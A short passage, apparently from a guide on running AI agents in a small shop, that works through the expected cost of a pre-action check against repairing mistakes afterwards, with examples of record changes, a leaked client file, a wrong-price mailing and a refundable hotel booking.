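The gate in the earlier cost example was worth running if a harmful action would lose more than about $67. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in an order that would lose the shop $1,000 if left alone but costs $10 to repair. If repair works 95% of the time, the expected loss is about $60 and the shop can do without the gate. If it works only 47% of the time, about the recovery rate of the small models in UndoBench, the expected loss is $535 and the gate is well worth running. Even with a $10 repair, the shop needs the gate unless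 repair works at least about 94% of the time.

Changes to the shop's own records can reach that level if the shop keeps a log and someone reviews it daily, but a leaked client file never can. The mailing with the wrong price falls in between. A correction costs little to send, but R also includes honouring the price for everyone who ordered before reading the correction, which could cost far more than checking the email before it went out.

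Whether an effect can be repaired can also change during the day. If a hotel allows free cancellation until six in the evening, an agent that books a room in the morning needs only a quick check that the rate is refundable and that someone will look at the booking before six. After six, the agent needs to run the full check before booking.
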